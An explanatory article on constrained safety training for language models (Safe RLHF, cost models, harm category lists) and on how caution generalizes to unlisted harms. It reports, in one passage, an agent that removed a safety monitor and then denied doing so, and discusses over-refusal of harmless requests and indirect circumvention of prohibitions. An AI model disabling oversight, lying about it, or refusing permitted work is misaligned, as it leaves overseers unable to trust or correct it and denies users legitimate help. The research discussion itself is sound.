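Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the more harmful answer has the higher score. The other two are small when unsafe answers score above 0 and safe answers score below 0.

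The ranking term can't set a safety limit by itself because it depends only on the difference between two scores. If two unsafe answers have scores of 3 and 1, the total loss is about 0.49. Subtracting 4 from both scores leaves the ranking term unchanged but raises the total loss to about 4.49. The increase comes from the two label terms, which fix zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe and so provide the fixed point that a budget needs.

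### The budget and the multiplier

Dai and colleagues first state their goal as a limit on every answer: C must never exceed 0. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they maximize average reward with a budget d on the average cost, as Ray and colleagues did in Safety Gym. The budget was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two. The multiplier λ follows this update, where α is a step size:

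ln(new λ) = ln λ + αλ (average cost − d)

The second round started with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.04. If the average cost at that point were 2, it would be 5 over budget. The logarithm of λ would then rise by 0.04 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.1, taking λ to about 0.55. Because the update changes the logarithm, λ stays above zero.

Training maximizes (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ) and penalizes the language model for differing too much from its starting version. The penalty limits how much one round can change the model's answers.

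Unlike Safety Gym, where costs are never negative, Safe RLHF gives safe answers negative costs, which can offset the cost of a harmful answer. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average 0, which meets the first round's budget.

### Two false answers

In an example from the BeaverTails annotation guide, a person asks whether it is safe to eat 4,000 mg of salt, and the chatbot says yes, provided the person controls their intake from other sources. The guide classes this answer as unsafe because it could mislead people and cause accidents, and places it in the category of misinformation about ethics, laws and safety.

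In the other, a person asks what happened on January 6. The chatbot describes a presidential election in Ukraine on that date in 2021, but no such election took place. The guide classes this answer as safe because the error doesn't involve safety, law or morality. Most people would still consider being misled about history a harm, though usually a small one.

The scores in this table are invented:

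| | Salt answer | January 6 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Misinformation about safety | None |
| Label | Unsafe (s = +1) | Safe (s = −1) |
| Cost after training | 2 | −2 |
| Reward | 3 | 3 |
| Combined score when λ = 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

If λ rises to 3, the salt answer's combined score falls to −0.75, so training strongly favors replacing it with a safer answer. But a true account of January 6 would also be safe. If its cost is also −2, no value of λ makes training favor it over the false one.

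Hitting the vase in Safety Gym has a cost of 0, whereas training pushes the cost of the false history below 0. The false history therefore helps the language model meet its cost budget, just as a true answer would.

The BeaverTails guide tells annotators to leave correctness out of the helpfulness ranking too, so the reward model may not catch the error either. Between two similarly helpful answers, annotators should prefer the more persuasive and specific one, which means a confident falsehood can rank higher. In PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy comes first in the helpfulness ranking, so a false answer should earn a lower reward even when it has no cost.

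### Where the list enters training

The list can affect which questions the dataset contains. For PKU-SafeRLHF, language models wrote 77.6% of the questions, one category at a time. Ji and colleagues gave these models 30 examples and a set of safety guidelines for each category, and every new question had to violate a guideline. A harm without a category therefore had no questions designed to provoke it.

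BeaverTails is less restricted in this respect because its questions came from earlier collections of attempts to provoke chatbots. For Safe RLHF, researchers also attacked the model before the second and third rounds and added the questions that exposed new weaknesses. Such attacks can uncover a harm that nobody had listed. One of the added questions was about the advantages of restricting access to education. The second-round model listed several, and the third-round model refused.

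Annotators who follow the 14 categories exactly label a harmful answer as safe if it fits none of them. PKU-SafeRLHF gives annotators a little more freedom because its guide defines unsafe content broadly, including physical, psychological, social, economic, political, emotional and other harm. But GPT-4 suggests a label first, and its instructions require "strict adherence to the provided list". An annotator who notices an unlisted harm has to overrule that suggestion, and the official rule still counts an answer as safe if it poses no risk in any of the 19 categories.

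The list of 14 harm categories affects the cost model only through the labels and rankings. The loss has no term for the categories, so the network isn't trained to identify them. It has to learn from the text what unsafe answers have in common.

### Why a learned cost can go beyond its list

An object left out of Safety Gym's cost function always adds zero cost, whereas a cost model scores every answer, including answers about subjects no annotator saw. The cost model also starts as a language model that has already learned a lot about how words and topics relate.

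For example, BeaverTails has no category for environmental damage. Suppose none of its questions concerned pollution, and a chatbot explained how to secretly dump factory waste into a river. The explanation would resemble labeled answers about hiding other crimes, so the cost model would probably score it as harmful. Safety Gym's robots have no similar way to connect vases with hazards.

The rankings also contain information that the categories lack. When two answers are both safe, BeaverTails annotators should give the higher safety rank to the one with more objective evidence, a more balanced view or less legal risk. A cost model that learns these preferences could apply them to an unlisted harm.

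In one experiment, Ji and colleagues replaced the BeaverTails cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category. They compared each resulting language model with Alpaca-7B, the model all of them started from:

| Source of the cost | Wins on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model with rankings | 82.57% | 85.57% |
| Highest of the 14 classifier scores | 64.50% | 74.00% |
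| Average of the 14 classifier scores | 59.07% | 69.43% |

The learned ranking clearly improved on a direct count of listed harms. The experiment doesn't show whether the ranking also covered unlisted harms, because GPT-4 was the judge and its instructions named the same 14 categories.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) reports that constrained training made answers less harmful on HarmBench, a set of hostile questions that neither the reward model nor the cost model had trained on. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), which uses a different training method, harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training questions, and from 16.5% to 4.4% in better-represented categories. Both are reductions of about three-quarters, so training may need only a few examples of a harm to reduce it. Neither result establishes whether training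 reduces a kind of harm that has no examples in the training data.

### Why that reach is not guaranteed

When an unlisted harm appears in the training data with a safe label, the cost model learns that such answers are harmless. If the harm had been absent from the data, the model could still have generalized to it. In the January 6 example, the label counteracts whatever the model has learned elsewhere about the dangers of misinformation. More data labeled under the same rules would reinforce this error.

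The cost model also makes errors on listed harms. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, it incorrectly classified about one answer in seven as safe or unsafe. Because the language model is trained against the cost model's scores, it can drift toward answers whose harm those scores underestimate. Dai and colleagues partly address this by collecting new answers and training a new cost model each round, but annotators still label the new answers according to the list.

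A cost model can also score harmless answers as harmful. A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix resembles a request for help with poisoning someone, and a high score for the answer would discourage useful safety advice. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, sets a separate budget for refusals of harmless requests, in effect adding excessive caution to the list of harms.

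### Results over three rounds

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot that often gave harmful answers:

| Round | Budget | Cost model ranks a pair correctly | Cost model labels an answer correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| 2 | −3 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| 3 | −3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |

The drop in labeling accuracy after the first round may reflect harder questions, since that is when the researchers began adding their own attacks.

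On the evaluation questions, human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. When people compared the two models' answers directly, the final model gained 238 Elo points for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness. Under the standard Elo formula, it would win about 80% of comparisons on harmlessness and 89% on helpfulness. GPT-4's judgments gave gains of 268 points for harmlessness and 245 for helpfulness.

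The model also became more helpful, so it didn't become safe just by refusing everything, as a robot might by standing still. The multiplier also did better than a fixed penalty. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and those in the middle still did worse than Safe RLHF.

These evaluations mostly measured listed harms. Some of the questions were written for the 14 categories, some came from public datasets left out of training, and the rest were a held-out tenth of the researchers' attacks. GPT-4's instructions for judging harmlessness listed all 14 categories. An answer with an unlisted harm could therefore count as safe in both training and testing. The 2.45% figure is good evidence that the method reduced the listed harms, but little evidence about any others.

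The cost model does not account for all of the improvement in such experiments. In a later comparison in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, a model trained only for helpfulness beat its starting model on harmlessness 60.7% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. The paper concludes that helpfulness and harmlessness tend to rise together in language models, unlike speed and safety in robots. Dai and colleagues stress that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. Both can be right if better-written answers are usually safer, except for detailed replies to dangerous requests.

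Across three versions of Alpaca, models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF beat models trained on the earlier BeaverTails dataset in 86.5% to 92.3% of comparisons on harmlessness. The questions and the labeling process changed along with the categories, so the longer list of categories may have contributed little to the improvement. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the categories in both datasets may not cover every harm.

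### The same labels in 2025 and 2026

Alpaca-7B is long out of date, but researchers still use the datasets and the cost models trained on them. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small language model under a cost limit, using questions from PKU-SafeRLHF and a cost model that the Safe RLHF team released. Its cost therefore has whatever gaps the original labels had. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), which balances several goals without a cost limit, trains on BeaverTails and also scores answers with a released cost model. It uses the newer GPT-5.1 as a judge but keeps the judging instructions from 2023. A stronger judge can apply the 14 categories more accurately and still not check for harms outside them.

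Some newer methods, such as SafeDPO, as described in *BSO* (2026), drop the cost model but keep the safe and unsafe labels. When annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two before training, so the safe answer is always treated as the preferred one. If the false account of January 6 is labeled safe, this step does not demote it.

Several other methods change how strictly the cost is enforced, but none of them adds a harm that the cost leaves out. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. It also describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* constrains the whole distribution of costs and can give extra weight to the worst answers, which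 makes it harder for many very safe answers to offset a terrible one. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original multiplier update to models that handle images. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) reduces the swings that such updates cause, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

A few methods do change what the cost covers. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) rewrites the 14 BeaverTails categories as a safety policy that users can adjust, so they could add a harm by describing it, much as HazardWorld users can type a new rule. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) allows separate limits for harms such as toxicity, deception and privacy violations, and requires every version of the model used during training to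 meet them all. With separate limits, a model cannot offset more deception with less toxicity, but someone still has to name each harm before it can be limited.

"Safety as a Budget" shows that a list can also exclude harms before any answer is evaluated. The data divides questions into harmful and harmless ones, and the limit on harmful help applies only to the harmful ones. A dangerous answer to a question classed as harmless therefore doesn't count toward the limit, even if the scoring model would have rated it dangerous.

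## Language-model harms outside the categories

BeaverTails lists 14 categories of language-model harm and PKU-SafeRLHF lists 19. These are two of many possible lists, and a model that does well against one may still cause harms that appear only on another.

### Lists with 5 to 314 categories

| List | Categories | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| LinguaSafe | 5 | Sorting harmful prompts |
| AILuminate | 12 | Grading the safety of chatbots |
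| PKU-SafeRLHF | 19 | Labeling answers for safety training |
| AIR 2024 | 314 | Collecting the risks named in laws and company policies |

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a consortium that runs industry benchmarks, and has more than 24,000 test prompts, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. Its categories are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialized advice on subjects such as health and law. The AI Alliance says the list focuses on activities that are usually illegal in most jurisdictions.

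According to *SHARD* (2026), LinguaSafe has only five categories: crimes and illegal activities, explicit content, fairness and justice, harm and misuse, and privacy and property. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compiles a much longer list from AI companies' policies and from rules in the EU, the US and mainland China.

The lists disagree about which harms deserve a category:

| Harm | AILuminate | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF |
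|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Environmental damage | No | No | Yes |
| Self-harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cybercrime | Under non-violent crimes | No | Yes |
| Bad medical or legal advice | Yes | Only as misinformation about laws or safety | No |

A harm without its own category may still fall under a broader one. An annotator using PKU-SafeRLHF's categories could label encouragement of self-harm as physical or psychological harm. Advice on dumping waste in a river would probably count as a non-violent crime in AILuminate, but only where dumping is illegal.

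A list with more categories doesn't always cover a wider range of harms. According to *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), 145 of the 314 AIR categories belong to one group, which covers fundamental rights, discrimination, privacy and crime. Another group includes risks from operating AI systems, which the shorter lists leave out. But every category comes from an existing law or policy, so the list can't contain a harm that no lawmaker or company has written about.

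Long lists are also hard to apply. An annotator who spent five seconds on each AIR category would need 26 minutes to label one answer. And the lists keep growing. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added about 200 categories from nine new frameworks, bringing the total to more than 1,700 entries.

SHARD, a safety-training method, makes a hazard list easier to extend because it generates guidelines for a new category from the name a developer supplies. But its classifier for unlabeled prompts has to put every prompt into one of the five LinguaSafe categories, even if the prompt fits none of them.

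### Harm spread over many steps

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an email in the style of a bank, then a login page, then a way to send a message to 5,000 addresses. Each answer could pass for ordinary office work and get a safe label, although together they make up a scam. Safe RLHF's cost model learns from labels on single answers, and safe answers have negative costs. If these three answers each had a cost of −2, they would help the model stay within its cost limit.

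*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) proposes TrajSafe, a guard that monitors the whole interaction. TrajSafe did substantially better than the best existing guard tested on AgentHarm, a set of malicious multi-step tasks involving kinds of threat that TrajSafe's training didn't include. It also slowed the chatbot less, by 34% compared with 90%. This is some evidence that caution can generalize to new threats, but the tasks in AgentHarm are openly malicious, so the guard didn't have to recognize harm in requests that looked innocent.

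Agents can also do harm through actions that their answers don't describe. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and AILuminate have no category for disabling oversight. An annotator who labeled only the agent's final message might also miss the lie, since they would need the agent's activity log to know that the message was false.

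*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) examines safety in agents that learn by imitation. A teacher agent running on GPT-5.2 followed written safety rules, and a student learned from the teacher's behavior on 24 tasks without receiving the rules. The test used six other tasks. Because the rules stayed the same, this experiment, like most of the robot transfer tests, changes the task but not the kind of harm.

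### Training on one harm and testing another

In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) withheld whole categories of harm from safety training. They started with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it only to be helpful. They then trained copies of it on 500 more examples of helpful answers and 500 of safe ones.

The safe answers covered many kinds of harm for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others. Del Pinal and colleagues removed any harassment example that also involved weapons, and any illegal-act example that also involved misinformation. They then tested the harassment-only models on chemical and biological harm, and the models trained only on illegal acts on misinformation.

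Another model wrote the safe answers by revising harmful ones according to a *constitution*, a written set of principles. There were four constitutions, three based on ethical theories and one on deference to humans. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer:

| Constitution | Chemical and biological, trained on harassment only | Chemical and biological, trained on many harms | Misinformation, trained on illegal acts only | Misinformation, trained on many harms |
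|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 97.6 | 97.6 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 44.3 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| Deontology (duties) | 36.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Consequentialism (outcomes) | 31.9 | 13.8 | 24.4 | 5.2 |
| Deference to humans | 44.3 | 10.5 | 28.9 | 24.1 |

Training on one category of harm also greatly reduced harm in others. Averaged over the four constitutions, training only on harassment achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in chemical and biological harm that broad training did. For misinformation, training only on illegal acts achieved about 86% of the reduction from broad training. But the harassment-only models still gave harmful answers to 32% to 44% of chemical and biological requests, which is far too many for a public chatbot.

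Del Pinal and colleagues took their test questions from HarmBench but left out its copyright category because even the broadly trained models did badly on it. They think the training questions probably contained too few good examples about copyright.

A separate experiment found the same weakness in a harm classifier. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) withheld four topics from the training data of a model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The model did about as well on three of them as it did after full training, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%.

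A likely reason is that copyright requests don't resemble other harmful ones. A request for the full text of a novel sounds like one any reader might make, whereas requests for poison and for stolen passwords both suggest that somebody will get hurt. Caution may therefore generalize best between harms that look alike in text.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) finds that models produce different types of harmful answer with a shared internal mechanism. The researchers *pruned* a model, removing some of its weights, using examples from one category of harm. They then tested it on another category, after removing any examples that belonged to both. The shared mechanism may explain why training against one type of harm can also reduce others, since several harms may depend on the same weights. The Safety Gym robots had separate inputs for hazards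 and vases, with no such link between them.

### Caution that spreads to harmless requests

Stronger safety training can also make a model refuse requests that only look dangerous, which researchers call *over-refusal*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", an ordinary question about stopping a computer program.

XSTest, a common benchmark for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. Current models now rarely fail tests of this kind. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks, 5,914 of them harmless. Results on the older over-refusal benchmarks were close to saturated, so those benchmarks no longer distinguish well between models.

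The researchers repeated the prompts that the models had refused, leaving out the clearly harmful ones. The models were still inconsistent, each refusing between 9 and 144 of these prompts on some attempts and answering them on others.

Refusals are also hard to count. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an automatic classifier gave Anthropic's models low refusal rates on 100 unsafe prompts. The models had directed people to support services without doing what they asked, but the classifier counted this as engaging with the request. Under the guidelines in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a reply that seems helpful but withholds the main information counts as a refusal. The same reply could therefore count as a refusal in one study but not in another. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) avoids part of this problem by labeling refusal and harm separately.

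Even an accurate count of refusals wouldn't show whether a model recognizes unlisted harm. Suppose researchers test a model on 100 requests that involve an unlisted harm and 100 harmless requests that look similar, before and after two kinds of safety training. With invented numbers, the refusals might be:

| Model | Unlisted harm | Harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 20 | 5 |
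| After training A | 60 | 45 |
| After training B | 60 | 5 |

Both kinds of training prevent the same amount of unlisted harm. But training A adds 40 refusals in each column, so it only makes the model more reluctant to answer, like a robot that protects vases by barely moving. Training B teaches the model to tell the two kinds of request apart. A study that reports only the first column can't distinguish the two kinds of training.

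The same caveat applies to the withheld-category results of Del Pinal and colleagues, who counted every refusal as safe. A model that refused everything would therefore have had a harm rate of 0.

Refusal is also the wrong remedy for some unlisted harms. A chatbot that declines to discuss history avoids saying anything false about January 6, but a person who asks what happened that day doesn't get the true answer they need.

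### Displacement and failure to generalize

None of these experiments shows that optimizing helpfulness under a category-based cost increases harm outside the categories. Many instead show that caution about the listed categories does not fully extend to other harms.

Suppose a model trained only for helpfulness gives harmful answers to 40% of requests in an unlisted category. If adding a limit on listed harms during training lowers that rate to 20%, the limit has generalized to the unlisted category. If the rate stays at 40%, the limit has not generalized. Harm has been displaced into the unlisted category only if the rate rises above 40%.

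By this standard, the results of Del Pinal and colleagues show caution spreading in every case. However, their experiment could hardly have detected displacement. The helpful-only model already gave harmful answers to 97.6% of chemical and biological requests, so the rate could rise by at most 2.4 points. They also trained on written examples, with no cost model and no multiplier, so nothing pushed the model to recover lost reward in an unlisted area.

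OpenAI's safe-completion training comes closer to the constrained setup because it aims for helpful answers within a limit on unsafe output. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), this method maintained or improved safety in every category while making answers more helpful. The categories were illicit behavior, erotic content, hate and sensitive topics, and more than half of the prompts concerned illicit behavior. The results by category don't cover harms outside those four.

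Displacement is still plausible in language models. If a cost penalizes detailed answers to risky questions and the reward favors confidence, training might favor confident answers that are vague or wrong. The loophole experiment by Liu and colleagues is only weak evidence for this, because its training rewarded new loopholes directly.

Researchers could test this directly with the BeaverTails data. They would choose one type of harm, such as privacy violation, relabel answers with only that harm as safe, rank answers without regard to it, and train a new cost model. They would then train language models with progressively tighter budgets and compare their privacy violations with those of a model trained only for helpfulness. The starting rate of violations would have to be moderate so that it could rise or fall. Repeating the test with the privacy examples removed instead of relabeled would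 show how much of any effect came from teaching the cost model that privacy violations are safe.

### Training on principles and reasons

The main alternative to a longer list is to teach a model why certain behavior is harmful, so that it can recognize harms that nobody listed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for Anthropic's Claude models. It generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, explains the rules it does include, and keeps a few hard constraints that Claude should never break.

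Askell and colleagues argue that narrow training can have broad effects. They worry that a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. That attitude could then affect its answers on unrelated subjects. They add that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

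Del Pinal and colleagues provide some support for the claim about broad effects. They asked models trained only on harassment examples whether they agreed with statements about ethics. The model trained on consequentialist answers took the utilitarian side 84% of the time, compared with 35% for the model trained on deontological answers. The models had evidently learned something more general about ethics from the harassment examples.

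OpenAI has moved partly in the same direction with its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the document around five values: serving what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. The company also wants its models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimizing harm includes both respecting firm boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. Those consequences can include harms that don't belong to any category.

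Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out a new instruction that models shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. This addresses the nearest unblocked strategy problem with a general rule. Yudkowsky's imagined AI would break it by building a separate machine to drug people, so its programmers wouldn't need a new patch for that case.

Mowshowitz still considers the Model Spec a set of rules for action, in contrast to Claude's constitution, which emphasizes character. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Users can now override the instruction to control side effects, although he cites a view that this changes little in practice.

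Recent experiments suggest that reasoning about principles can help. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about principles supplied with a request. This reduced serious violations of principles absent from training, even in unfamiliar subject areas. Under hostile testing, the refusal rate barely changed, but more refusals gave a reason based on a principle and offered an alternative. *STAR-S* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety rules, found that including general rules reduced over-refusal with little effect on safety.

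Someone still had to write the new principles in the Reflect-Reasoning tests, just as someone had to write the English rules in HazardWorld. The experiments therefore show that a model can apply an unfamiliar principle, but not that it will identify a harm that no principle mentions.

It is also unclear how much the reasons contribute. All the safety-trained models in the Del Pinal experiment learned from answers based on a constitution, so there was no comparison with plain refusals. "Refuse without Refusal" trains models on refusal statements alone, reasons alone, or both. Repeating that comparison with one category withheld from training would show whether reasons help caution spread to the withheld category.

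### The case for fixed rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published seven months before the October revision, makes a case for explicit rules. It argues that a more intelligent model won't automatically know which trade-offs people want, because people disagree about values. If the model were told only to be helpful and safe, people would have no specific boundary to debate, and the model would decide every case.

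Written rules also make behavior predictable. If a chatbot refuses to help with a business plan for a tobacco company, a user can check the Model Spec, find an example where the chatbot should help, and report the refusal as a bug. If the chatbot had only a general instruction to act with care, the user and the developer could argue indefinitely about whether the refusal was correct.

Auditing depends on agreement between assessors, which improved in the BeaverTails project when narrower judgments replaced a single broad one. Two auditors counting privacy violations will probably get similar totals, but they may disagree about whether a model has good judgment. Principles can still support some accountability. Oxford AI Ethics' *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes that the constitution defines terms, gives examples and ranks priorities, which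 provides concrete tools for interpreting Claude's decisions.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules also make violations easier to identify and models harder to manipulate. They think rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to pressure the model. A rule against helping to build weapons of mass destruction meets all three conditions.

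The training methods in earlier sections also need a number to compare with the budget. A list of harms provides one directly, through counts or labels. A principle needs a judge to turn it into a score, and the judge can miss harms too, as the one in HazardArena missed every hazard to property.

OpenAI acknowledges that no training process can cover every situation and that a model may generalize from its training in unintended ways. To find failures that its written rules don't cover, it relies partly on public feedback and on problems that appear in use. It can then add these harms to the rules, but usually only after somebody has encountered them.
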